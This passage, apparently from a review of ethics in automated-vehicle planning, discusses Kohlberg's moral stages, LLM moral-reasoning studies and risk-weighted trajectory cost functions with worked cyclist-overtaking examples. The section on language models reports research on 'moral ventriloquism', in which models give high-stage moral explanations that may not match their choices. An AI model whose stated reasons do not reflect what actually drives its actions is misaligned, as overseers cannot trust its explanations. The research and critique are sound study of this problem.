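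They also predict that income, education, culture and driving experience affect people's judgements. They acknowledge that these predictions are untested, and some have little support. The one about driving experience, for example, rests on studies of age. They still suggest that developers could adjust cars for different countries, such as by changing how readily a car breaks a traffic rule to benefit a group. That seems premature, and even an accurate prediction of a country's average attitude would not show what risks a cyclist there has agreed to bear.

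The framework draws on earlier interviews by Rhim, Lee and Lee (2020) with 33 Koreans and 37 Canadians about unavoidable crashes. In one scenario, the participant is driving a truck when a small car swerves into the truck's lane. The participant can hit the car and kill its negligent driver, or steer into a utility pole and suffer a serious injury. The researchers used K-means clustering, which groups people with similar answers, and identified three types of moral reasoning: Moral Altruist, Moral Non-determinist and Moral-Deontologist. The altruists mostly expressed guilt and empathy and tended to protect everyone, including negligent drivers. Korean participants were more likely to decide according to context, and Canadians were more likely to spare the larger number.

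These types are not stages in either sense, since they have no order and people do not move through them. K-means also requires the analyst to set the number of groups, so the interviews do not show that there are exactly three kinds of moral reasoner. The interviews are more useful as a source of reasons that a larger survey should offer its respondents.

### Goodall's three phases

In 2014, Goodall proposed that the engineering itself proceed in phases. In the first phase, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on explicit rules and publish them, so that a carmaker cannot secretly give its own passengers too much protection. The rules state, for example, that injury is preferable to death, that property damage is preferable to injury, and that vulnerable road users take priority. A separate safety metric is used to choose between two options that would cause similar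 injuries. If the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, the car brakes and tries to avoid the collision.

In the second phase, a neural network learns from simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. The first-phase rules stay in force as limits, and the network learns only what to do in cases those rules don't settle. Goodall warns that the network could learn morals nobody intended from a narrow set of training examples.

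The third phase requires the system to explain its decisions in natural language, because engineers who do not know why a car acted as it did cannot be sure they will prevent it from doing so again. Goodall suggests extracting rules from the network and translating them into words, but notes that a rule cannot accurately represent every decision.

He compares the sequence to a child's moral education. Parents enforce limits before a child can reason well and encourage more mature reasoning, although the child may never reach the highest stage. The comparison supports setting limits on a learner before trusting it. Waymo similarly uses an onboard check on its learned trajectories.

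The comparison is weaker as an account of moral growth. A child can ask what a limit is for and object to it, while a network that matches people's scores may have learned only which actions they rate highly. A car in the third phase has not reached a higher moral stage than one in the first. It may drive exactly the same way and differ only in its ability to output an explanation.

### Sorting documents and ranking vehicles

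Few studies directly apply Kohlberg's stages to automated vehicles, and no published study appears to have assigned a stage to a vehicle. Goodall mentions moral stages only in his comparison with a child. Rhim and colleagues use Kohlberg mainly to predict that more educated passengers will think more about a crash's overall consequences. The theory has been applied to human drivers for longer. Denton, in *Social Drinking, Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior*, gave 40 adults who were drinking socially two of Kohlberg's dilemmas and a real-life one about drink-driving. More recent traffic research, such as that by Cecchini and colleagues, uses the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. The uses considered below are therefore proposals that nobody has tried on a working vehicle.

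The most modest use of a stage-based account is to sort the justifications in a design document. For example, a developer might have to defend the gap its cars leave when passing a cyclist. "A smaller gap would get us fined" is a Stage 1 reason, "customers dislike waiting" is Stage 2, and "the code requires 1.5 metres" is Stage 4. If every reason for a setting is about fines and sales, a reviewer can see that nobody has considered what the cyclist might object to.

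The stage labels do not show whether the gap is large enough. A Stage 4 reason may be decisive, as in Germany when the code forbids a pass. Two developers can also give post-conventional reasons for different choices. One may defend the close pass because it minimises total risk, and the other the middle pass because people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would accept it.

Kohlberg's scale is not neutral between them either. According to *The Moral Development of the Child*, he drew heavily on Kant and Rawls in developing Stage 6, and he claimed that only justice met the formal requirements for a universal moral principle. Tanmay and colleagues place laws that maximise welfare, as the majority sees it, in a subdivision of Stage 5. A reviewer who graded the two documents by stage would be using a psychological scale to settle a dispute in ethics, and would probably favour the middle pass.

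Ranking the vehicles themselves by stage is a worse idea. Suppose two companies use identical software, and their cars yield to the same pedestrian with the same margin. One company writes in its documents that it wants to avoid fines, and the other writes that every life has equal worth. A ranking based on these documents would put the first company's car at Stage 1 and the second's at Stage 6, although both cars pose the same risk to the pedestrian.

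We also cannot infer a stage of moral judgement from the car's behaviour. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driving agent under a rule they called Kantian, which required it to hold its course in all 200 scenarios. The agent learned to do so, but the researchers say this is not evidence of Kantian reasoning, because a program that ignored its inputs would do the same.

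A good argument for applying the ranking to people is that their reasons predict how they will behave in new situations. A driver who stops only to avoid fines, for example, may not stop where there are no police. Two cars with identical software would not differ in this way. If their software differs, a tester can compare what they do at an unpoliced crossing without assigning a stage to either.

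### Scoring the explanations of language models

A developer could instead score the explanations that a system produces. Researchers have tried this with language models, which some driving systems now use. In 2023, Tanmay and colleagues gave seven models the Defining Issues Test. GPT-3 scored no better than chance, while GPT-4's P-score matched that of a typical graduate student.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 language models six dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem. They asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a Kohlberg stage to each of more than 600 open-ended responses.

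| Stage | Models' responses | Approximate human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

86% of the responses were at Stage 5 or 6. The models' average stages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and how the models were asked made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training rewards talk of rights and dignity, so models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They call this interpretation "moral ventriloquism".

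They note that the average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and argue that people vary more. However, *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) describes Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test as treating the consistent use of moral principles as a sign of competence. On that view, the same result could count in the models' favour.

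Kasat and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices matched their reasons. The association was fairly strong (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 1 is perfect), but some models gave Stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. The gaps were largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for large models with extra training in reasoning.

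This check is flawed because Kohlberg's theory does not assign stages to choices. Someone can decide for or against stealing the drug at any level of reasoning. A better check would work out which option the principle in the explanation favours and compare it with what the car did. If the stated principle is to protect the most exposed person but the car takes the close pass, its explanation and action contradict each other, whatever stage the wording suggests.

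The human shares in Kasat and colleagues' study are also approximate, and the study names the Moral Machine as a source for its human baseline, although that website recorded people's choices and not their reasons. The three judge models gave similar average scores, from 5.35 to 5.47, but they could still have disagreed on individual responses, and no human scorers checked them. The researchers acknowledge that their results may be circular, because the training and the top of Kohlberg's scale may reward the same kind of language. They offer a model trained for coding as a partial control and say that it scored lower, but its average of 5.33 was higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the 5.00 of a general model of similar size from the same family.

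Different tests can also give very different impressions of the same model. DeepSeek R1 averaged Stage 5.33 in this study. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports Defining Issues Test scores of 35 out of 100 in English and 29 in Chinese, and interprets them as showing reasoning somewhere between self-preservation and social convention. The two scales are not directly comparable, but if a regulator accepted either test as evidence of moral maturity, the developer could choose the more flattering one.

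It seems fairly well established that models readily produce high-stage language, so such language can't be used as evidence that a car is safe. The claim that no moral reasoning lies behind the language is much less well established. Kasat and colleagues say that showing this would require studying the models' internal workings.

### Objections to the theory

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had based his stages on interviews with boys and men and had ranked justice above care for particular people. A driver who stops because an old man at the kerb looks frightened might score at Stage 3, below one who cites the traffic code. Later reviews, including one by Lawrence Walker in 1984, found few differences between men's and women's scores. These findings weaken the charge that the scoring disadvantages women, but they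 do not show that care belongs below law. There is a good case against ranking care below law for a vehicle that shares the road with frightened or unsteady people.

Critics also argue that the theory favours individualistic cultures. John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and concluded that the stages up to about Stage 4 could be regarded as universal, which answers part of the criticism. The post-conventional stages (5 and 6) have less support. *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* describes a revision by John Gibbs, who removed them partly because they were not consistent across cultures. This matters for an international standard because the P-score counts only these two stages.

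A further objection is that good reasoning may not lead to good conduct, although the *Validity study* cites research that associates higher levels of moral judgement with moral behaviour. Evidence about driving mostly concerns the narrower question of whether a driver feels that a particular act is wrong. *The Relationship between Norms and Risky Driving Behavior*, a review, includes a study of 1,403 traffic offenders in England in which this feeling had a correlation of −0.48 with later speeding. In a Norwegian study of 1,025 people, its correlation with the intention not to drink and drive was only 0.16. Squaring these correlations shows that the feeling accounts for about 23% of the variation in speeding and 3% of the variation in intention. Neither study measured Kohlberg stages, so a driver's stage could be a better or worse predictor.

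Engineers can make the connection between judgement and action much tighter in software than it is in people. If they write a limit into the planner, the car will apply it whenever its inputs are correct, whether or not anyone could defend the limit with Stage 6 reasoning. But if one component drives and another writes the explanation, the explanation may have little to do with what caused the action, as can happen with people.

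Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, explains that Kohlberg counted behaviour as moral only if an explicit moral principle motivated it. This seems to exclude a driver who makes a split-second swerve without thinking. Darcia Narvaez and Daniel Lapsley reply that much moral behaviour is automatic. Their objection has less force against hand-written rules for vehicles, since developers can adopt an explicit principle years before the car has to swerve. With a learned policy, perhaps nobody chose the principle behind a particular swerve.

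The psychologist Jonathan Haidt goes further, arguing that people usually judge by intuition first and then reason to justify the result. If he is right, Kohlberg's interviews score justifications that may not have caused the judgement. Interviewers cannot easily test this because they cannot return a driver to the same moment with one detail changed. Engineers can test an automated vehicle's explanation this way in simulation. If the explanation is that the car slowed because a person might be hidden behind a van, they can rerun the scene without the van and see whether the car still slows.

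## Putting risk distribution into the planner's cost function

Engineers can make a planner weigh several ethical principles at once by expressing each principle as a number and adding the numbers. In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a cost function with three principles: lowest total risk, equal treatment and priority for the worst-off. In 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues turned it into a complete planner, added responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk, and ran it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the early steps more fully.

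### Generating and sorting trajectories

The planner locates the car by its distance along a reference path, usually the centre of a lane, and its sideways offset from that path. It picks a range of offsets and speeds that the car could reach in two seconds, then computes a smooth trajectory from the car's current position to each combination. For example, five offsets and five speeds give 25 candidate trajectories.

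Geisslinger chose a two-second planning horizon because longer horizons took more computing time without a significant improvement. But overtaking can take longer than that. A car at 50 km/h needs about three seconds to get from 15 metres behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h to 15 metres ahead. If an oncoming car is 80 metres away and also doing 50 km/h, the two cars will meet after 2.9 seconds, which is just before the pass is over and beyond the end of the first plan. The planner replans at every time step, so it will soon detect the danger, but by then the car may already have pulled out.

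The planner sorts the candidates into four levels: physically impossible, on course for a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It considers only the highest level that contains any trajectories, and picks the one with the lowest cost:

$$J_{total}(u)=\begin{cases}J_{Risk}(u)+J_{Comfort}(u)+J_{Mobility}(u) & \text{if valid trajectories exist}\\ J_{Risk}(u) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

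Here $u$ is a trajectory and each $J$ is a cost. Comfort covers acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and mobility covers how quickly the car gets to its destination. When no trajectory is valid, the planner uses only the risk cost.

### Calculating each person's risk

A neural network predicts where each road user will go. Its inputs are up to two seconds of that person's recent movement, the movement of others nearby and a picture of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it gives a most likely position and a two-dimensional bell curve around it. The collision probability $p$ is roughly the share of that curve that falls inside the automated car's planned outline:

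$$p\approx\int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(X,Y)\,dX\,dY$$

In this formula, $f$ is the probability density of the other road user's position, adjusted for that road user's shape, and $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the edges of the automated car.

Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. For a collision between road users A and B, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{v_{rel}}{1+m_A/m_B},\qquad v_{rel}^2=(v_A-v_B\cos\alpha)^2+(v_B\sin\alpha)^2$$

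where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed, $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel and $v_{rel}$ is the speed of one relative to the other. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into a cyclist who is travelling the same way at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The planner converts the change into harm $H$ with a logistic curve:

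$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{area}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_{area}$ to US crash records. The coefficient $c_{area}$ depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. $H$ is the estimated probability of an injury at level 3 ("serious") or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale, so $H = 0.5$ means an even chance of such an injury. The model does not distinguish between serious injury and death, and the researchers deliberately take no position on whether death is worse than lifelong disability.

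Each road user's risk on a trajectory is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any time $t$ within the two seconds:

$$R(u)=\max_t\; p(u,t)\,H(u,t)$$

For each road user, the planner takes the maximum risk over time because possible collisions 1.0 and 1.1 seconds ahead are usually the same collision, and adding their risks would count it twice. The drawback is that the planner ignores a second, separate danger from the same road user.

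The automated car may also collide with several different road users. For the check against the maximum acceptable risk, the planner combines the car's risk $R_j$ from each of them:

$$R_{car}(u)=1-\prod_j\bigl(1-R_j(u)\bigr)$$

If a car faces three possible collisions, each with a risk of 0.001, its combined risk is about 0.003. The planner cannot calculate a combined risk for other people because it does not estimate their collisions with one another. Comparing the car's combined risk with the risks estimated for other people would therefore make the car look worse off than it is. Geisslinger and colleagues recognised this problem in 2021 and suggested dividing the car's own risk by the number of possible collisions.

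The planner also assigns one risk to each vehicle, since it has no information about how many people are inside. A minibus with twelve passengers therefore counts once, just like a van with only a driver. That conflicts with the preferences of Krügel and Uhl's participants, who gave fuller vehicles more room.

### The principles as formulas

The risk cost adds up four of the five principles:

$$J_{Risk}(u)=w_BJ_B(u)+w_EJ_E(u)+w_MJ_M(u)-w_BJ_R(u)$$

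The developer chooses the weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$. The first term, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle, represents total risk:

$$J_B(u)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{|S_R|}R_i(u)}{|S_R|}$$

$R_i$ is the risk to road user $i$, and $|S_R|$ is the number of road users the car has detected, so the term is really an average. Equal treatment uses the average difference between two people's risks:

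$$J_E(u)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i(u)-R_j(u)|,\qquad n=|S_R|$$

The sum counts each pair of road users once, and the fraction in front divides it by the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$. Three road users make three pairs.

Priority for the worst-off uses the greatest possible harm and leaves out its probability:

$$J_M(u)=\Bigl[\max_i H_i(u)\Bigr]^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge 1$$

$H_i$ is the harm to road user $i$. A risk is a harm multiplied by a small probability, so harms are much larger numbers than risks, and the exponent $\gamma$ shrinks them to a similar size. It also increases the relative differences between harms. With $\gamma=1$, a harm of 0.5 counts 1.7 times as much as a harm of 0.3. With $\gamma=10$, it counts about 165 times as much. Geisslinger describes $\gamma$ as an empirically determined factor, but it is more than a technical setting because it affects how far the car will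 go to avoid the worst possible injury.

The responsibility term reduces the weight of a risk that someone has brought about:

$$J_R(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{|S_R|}r_i(u)\,R_i(u),\qquad 0\le r_i<1$$

Here $r_i$ is road user $i$'s share of responsibility. To detect a broken traffic rule, the planner computes the area each person could reach physically and legally. If a cyclist could collide with the car only by leaving that area, for example by riding through a red light, the planner assigns her responsibility for avoiding the collision. Drivers also get a small $r_i$ whatever they do, because their vehicles bring danger to the road. A driver who could run into someone from behind is responsible for keeping clear.

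Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of $r_i$ for each violation to future research. They hope the term will deter pedestrians who would step in front of a car because they know it will stop. But they accept that a car may be unable to tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for his life.

Their 2022 preprint also combines the responsibility term with total risk incorrectly. It divides the total-risk term by the number of road users but not the responsibility term. With three road users, the risk to someone with an $r_i$ of 0.5 adds a third of its value to the cost and subtracts half of its value. On these two terms alone, the planner would score a trajectory as better if it put that person in more danger. The researchers say that using $w_B$ for both terms prevents this, but it does so only if both are averages. Geisslinger warns about this problem in his thesis and replaces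 the second $w_B$ with $w_B/|S_R|$, so that a responsible person's risk always counts for something.

The maximum acceptable risk works as a filter outside the sum. If $U$ is the set of candidate trajectories and $R_{max}$ the limit, the planner chooses from

$$U_V=\begin{cases}\{u\in U: R(u)\le R_{max}\} & \text{if any trajectory meets the limit}\\ U & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers do not set a value for $R_{max}$. They suggest the current safety of human driving as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from automated vehicles.

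### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners. The "ethical" one weighted the principles equally, the "selfish" one minimised only the automated car's own risk, and the "standard" one did not account for risk. The 2,000 scenarios came from a public library and covered city, country and motorway driving in the US, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

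The table shows how the ethical planner changed the highest risks in each group.

| Group | Compared with the standard planner | Compared with the selfish planner |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Lower | Similar |
| All other road users | Lower | Lower |
| Vulnerable road users | Lower | Lower, by more than the car lost |

The paper describes these changes in words and charts, without percentages. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than the car did under the ethical planner, since a collision does them more harm.

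These results cover only the 100 highest risks in each group, chosen because most of the other values were close to zero under all three planners. That is a reasonable way to study dangerous moments, but it would not reveal a small, steady shift of risk in ordinary driving.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers measured risk with the same model that the ethical planner used to minimise it. Harm in simulated crashes is a more independent check. Total harm mostly followed the same pattern as calculated risk, but harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. They may be right, but the claim that people outside the car are better off under the ethical planner still rests mostly on calculated risk. When the paper came out,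 the researchers had tested the planner only in simulation. TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) describes road tests in a research vehicle called EDGAR as the next step.

### How the weights decide the cyclist example

The three passes from the cyclist example show how much the result depends on the weights. A simplified score adds the total risk, the highest individual risk and the differences between people's risks. The highest risk replaces the published worst-off term, which, as noted earlier, cannot distinguish between the passes. The middle pass is clearly best, with the lowest score of 17 + 6 + 2 = 25, compared with 19 + 9 + 16 = 44 for the wide pass and 13.2 + 12 + 22.8 = 48 for the close pass.

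Now suppose a developer gives total risk a weight of 0.8, the highest individual risk 0.15 and the differences 0.05.

| Weights (total, highest, differences) | Close pass | Middle pass | Wide pass | Wait behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 48 | 25 | 44 | 4.6 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05, with averages for totals and differences | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 |

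In the second row, the close pass beats the other two. The company could truthfully say that its planner considers total risk, the worst-off person and equality, yet among these passes the car would make the same choice if it considered total risk alone. If the developer leaves out the differences, the close pass wins once total risk has more than about 61% of the weight, which is not an extreme setting.

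The third row uses the same weights but divides the total and the differences by three, as the Munich formulas would. The car again chooses the middle pass. The weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 therefore don't determine on their own which pass the car will choose.

Averaging risk across road users also reduces the weight of each person's risk as the car detects more people. Geisslinger and colleagues use averages to keep the costs in the same range however many road users there are. Suppose the car also detects 20 pedestrians on the pavement who face almost no risk. On the close pass, the cyclist's risk of 12 adds 4 to the average when there are three road users, but only about 0.5 when there are 23. The cost of a 20-second delay stays the same, so the presence of bystanders makes the car more likely to put the cyclist at risk to save time, at least through this term.

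The overall size of the weights also matters. Weights of 1 each and weights of one third each rank the passes identically, but the delay penalty at which the middle pass scores better than waiting differs. The penalty must exceed 20.4 points with weights of 1, but only 6.8 points with weights of one third. The 2021 paper accordingly says that developers cannot set the weights for risk separately from those for other goals, such as smooth acceleration.

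No set of positive weights will select the wide pass, because the middle pass has a lower total, a lower highest risk and smaller differences. A developer who thinks the cyclist should have priority because she brings less danger to the road, as Berkey argues, cannot express that view by adjusting the three weights, but could do so through the responsibility term. If the passenger and the oncoming driver each had an $r_i$ of 0.5, the planner would count only half of their risk in the total, which would become 12.6 for the close pass, 11 for the middle and 10 for the wide. On total risk alone, the planner would then choose the wide pass. This result requires an $r_i$ above one third, but the Munich researchers intended only a small value for people in motor vehicles.

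A cap of 10 per person rules out the close pass regardless of the weights, because the cyclist's risk is 12. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the car would then take the middle pass. But someone has to choose the cap as well as the weights. A cap of 8 would also rule out the wide pass, which is the safest for the cyclist, because the passenger and the oncoming driver would each face a risk of 9.

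Geisslinger and colleagues say that all road users should agree on the weights and the limit, and that different countries or even individuals might want different ones. Geisslinger designed a survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to derive the weights from people's choices. A regulator would probably learn more from seeing what the car does in a fixed set of cases, such as the three passes, than from the weights.

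### Whether the principles belong together

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some of the principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

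The point about context seems right for the worst-off term. The Munich researchers trace this term to Rawls, who was asking how to arrange the basic institutions of a society in which people live their whole lives. His reasons for protecting the worst-off do not obviously apply to a two-second manoeuvre, in which the worst-off person is whoever might suffer the greatest injury, however unlikely that injury is.

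The 2021 paper also borrowed the idea of combining principles from research on who should receive scarce organs and other medical treatment. Geisslinger points out that the number of organs is fixed however doctors allocate them, while a car's choice of trajectory changes the total risk. He adds that risk, unlike an organ, has two parts, probability and harm. These differences mean that the combination needs its own defence for driving, though they do not rule out the comparison.

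The principles can easily conflict. In an example from Geisslinger, option A gives one person a 50% chance of a harm of size 1 and leaves a second person safe. Option B gives both people a 50% chance of a harm of size 0.6. Option A has the lower total risk (0.5 against 0.6), but equality and priority for the worst-off both favour option B. If the principles always agreed, the planner would need only one of them, so conflict alone is not a fatal objection. The problem is that a weighted sum always gives an answer but no reason why a given gain in equality is worth a given increase in total risk.

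Geisslinger and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest is in his thesis, submitted a few months after the criticism, where he argues against using each principle alone and cites the European expert group's advice to use shared ethical principles. His argument is good, but it does not show that a weighted sum is the right way to combine several principles.

Later work by both sides suggests they agree on how much remains to be decided. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), a thesis by another of the planner's authors, lists value-laden terms that still need a technical specification. Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on regulating dilemmas for self-driving cars. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of the book, quotes their view that "we the people have to decide" whom the cars should save.

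### Risk from each road user's point of view

The Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this is not enough. When the automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the planner has the car's exact planned path and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver did not see it coming and may feel in danger.

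They criticize the Munich planner for ignoring differences in how badly each party would be hurt and how much each party knows. The first criticism seems mistaken, since in the earlier collision the planner's harm formula gives the cyclist nearly 17 times the car's change in speed. The second is fair, because the planner uses the same collision probability for both parties.

Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each pair. $R^{e\leftarrow o}$ is the risk from the automated car's perspective of a collision with road user $o$, and $R^{o\leftarrow e}$ is the risk of the same collision from road user $o$'s perspective. For the second, the car has to estimate how uncertain that person is about what it will do next. The "egoistic" cost uses only the first kind of risk:

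$$J_{e,k}=w_R\sum_{n=k}^{k+N_P}\gamma(n-k)\left[\frac{1}{N_o}\sum_{o=1}^{N_o}R^{e\leftarrow o}_{n|k}\right]$$

Here $k$ is the current time step, $n$ is a future step, $N_P$ is the number of steps the car plans ahead, $N_o$ is the number of other road users and $w_R$ is a weight. The function $\gamma$, which has nothing to do with the Munich exponent, sets how much each future step counts. The notation $n|k$ means a forecast for step $n$ made at step $k$. The "altruistic" cost $J_{a,k}$ has the same form but uses $R^{o\leftarrow e}$, and the "collective" cost is the average of the two:

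$$J_{c,k}=\frac{J_{e,k}+J_{a,k}}{2}$$

The planner minimises one of these costs together with a penalty for straying from its intended path and speed.

The researchers' 683 scenarios consisted of 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recorded scenes from a US highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times each with the altruistic and collective costs, for low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. The collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% relative to the egoistic one and lowered the others' by 8.4% to 22.3%. It delayed the car only slightly. At the T-junctions, the car covered an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres with the collective planner and 52.3 with the egoistic one.

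The altruistic planner, which ignored the car's own risk, had the worst overall result. It put the car in much more danger than the collective planner did, without consistently making other people much safer.

In one merging scene, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers had a clear idea of its movements. When they were less certain, it slowed and joined behind the second car. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this as considerate driving, and in the blind-spot case it would be. But a car that applied the same logic to cyclists could leave less room for a rider who keeps looking over her shoulder than for one who never checks. This resembles Goodall's example of the car that always hits the motorcyclist with the helmet, because in both cases the more careful person faces more of the danger.

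The percentages compare two settings of the researchers' planner, so they do not show that it distributes risk better than the Munich one. The study also did not really test the blind-spot problem, because it gave every other road user in a scenario the same level of uncertainty. In a blind-spot case, one driver has not seen the car and the others have. The researchers acknowledge that reliable models of what other people expect a car to do hardly exist yet. The results do show that the choice of perspective can change what a car does, and that considering both perspectives need not slow it down much.

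### Errors in the probabilities and the harm model

A fair formula can still distribute risk badly if its inputs are wrong. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the Munich group's prediction network and found that it often forecast physically impossible movements and that its forecasts were overconfident, particularly for the first moments ahead. They replaced the network with a simpler model that assumes a constant speed and rate of turn.

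Estimated collision probabilities are very sensitive to overconfidence. Suppose a car plans to leave a cyclist a one-metre gap. If her sideways position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the chance that she closes the gap is about 2.3%. If the network predicts half that standard deviation, the estimate falls to about 0.003%, more than 700 times lower. No plausible change in the weights would compensate for an error that large.

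A single bell curve around one likely path also poorly describes someone with a real choice, such as a cyclist who may go straight on or turn left at a junction but is unlikely to do something in between. The 2023 planner includes only uncertainty about how visible road users will move. The 2021 paper proposed raising the collision probability near hidden areas, such as the pavement behind a parked van, but Geisslinger and colleagues did not include this in the version they tested. That version would therefore count no risk to a child behind the van, whatever the weights.

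The harm model reflects biases in its crash records. When the Munich researchers first fitted it, it predicted more harm from a hit on the driver's side than from the same hit on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is more often occupied. This would have biased a planner toward hitting the passenger's side, even with a child sitting there. The researchers corrected this by making the model symmetrical, but they could not correct for seat belts and airbags because the car has no information about them.

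An error in estimated harm can change which pass a planner chooses, even if its rule and weights stay the same. In the cyclist example, a collision has a severity of 0.5 for the cyclist, and the close pass has the lowest total risk. If the true severity is 0.8, perhaps because the cyclist is likely to hit a kerb when she falls, the totals become 20.4 for the close pass, 20 for the middle and 19.6 for the wide. A planner that minimises total risk would then choose the wide pass. The choice switches from close to wide at a severity of about 0.76. A developer who publishes a planner's weights should therefore also state how large an error in the harm estimates would change the car's choice.

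## Setting priorities and hard limits instead of weights

A planner that adds weighted terms will accept more danger to a cyclist whenever the gain elsewhere is large enough. Developers who want to rule out some of those trades can rank the requirements instead of weighting them. The planner then keeps the trajectories that do best on the top requirement, uses the second requirement to choose among those, and continues down the list. This is a lexicographic order. A hard limit, such as the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, is the simplest case, since a trajectory either meets it or fails it.

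### Two orders for the cyclist example

Suppose the only relevant law in the cyclist example is the ban on crossing the solid centre line, as it might be in a country with no minimum passing gap. The last two rows of the table show what the car does under two different priority orders.

| | Close pass | Middle pass | Wide pass | Wait behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the solid line | No | Yes | Yes | No |
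| Total risk | 13.2 | 17 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Delay in seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Law, then total risk, then progress | | | | Chosen |
| Law, then progress, then total risk | Chosen | | | |

Both orders discard the middle and wide passes. If total risk comes next, the car waits, because waiting has a total risk of 1.6 and the close pass has 13.2. It would still wait if the delay were 20 minutes. If progress comes next, the car takes the close pass without comparing the risks, even to save one second. A company could say that either car puts the law first and takes account of safety. Under German law, which also excludes the close pass, both cars would wait.

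Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, offers a way between these extremes by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk. The planner compares options only by how far they exceed that level:

$$e_i(\pi)=\max\{q_i(\pi)-\gamma_i,\;0\}$$

Here $\pi$ is what the car plans to do, $q_i(\pi)$ is the risk under rule $i$, and $\gamma_i$ is the threshold. Options at or below the threshold tie, so the next rule decides between them. Suppose the centre line is dashed and the rules cover, in order, the cyclist's risk, progress and total risk. With a threshold of 2, the wide pass and waiting tie on the first rule, and the car passes wide because that saves time. With a threshold of 6, the middle pass also ties, and the car takes it because it is as quick as the wide pass and has a lower total risk. Someone still has to justify the threshold, as they would a weight.

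Each rule can also have its own measure of risk. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, so it can distinguish the likely bruise from the unlikely death in the earlier example, even though both have the same expected harm. In the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the average harm is 0.01 for the bruise and 1 for the death. A developer could use this measure for serious injuries and an ordinary average for comfort.

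### Rulebooks and partial orders

Rulebooks come from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that scores how badly an outcome breaks a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the greatest excess speed, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly and as little as possible. A rule about harm might measure the kinetic energy a collision transfers to human bodies.

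A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities among them. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks less badly. The order can be partial, with some pairs of rules left unranked. In one example, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. The top rule is to get past the obstacle, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. The rules to stay in the lane and to keep clear of the obstacle come between them, and neither ranks above the other. This rulebook rules out stopping, but it does not determine whether the car should squeeze past inside the lane or cross the lane boundary. A regulator can leave that choice to manufacturers or add the missing priority.

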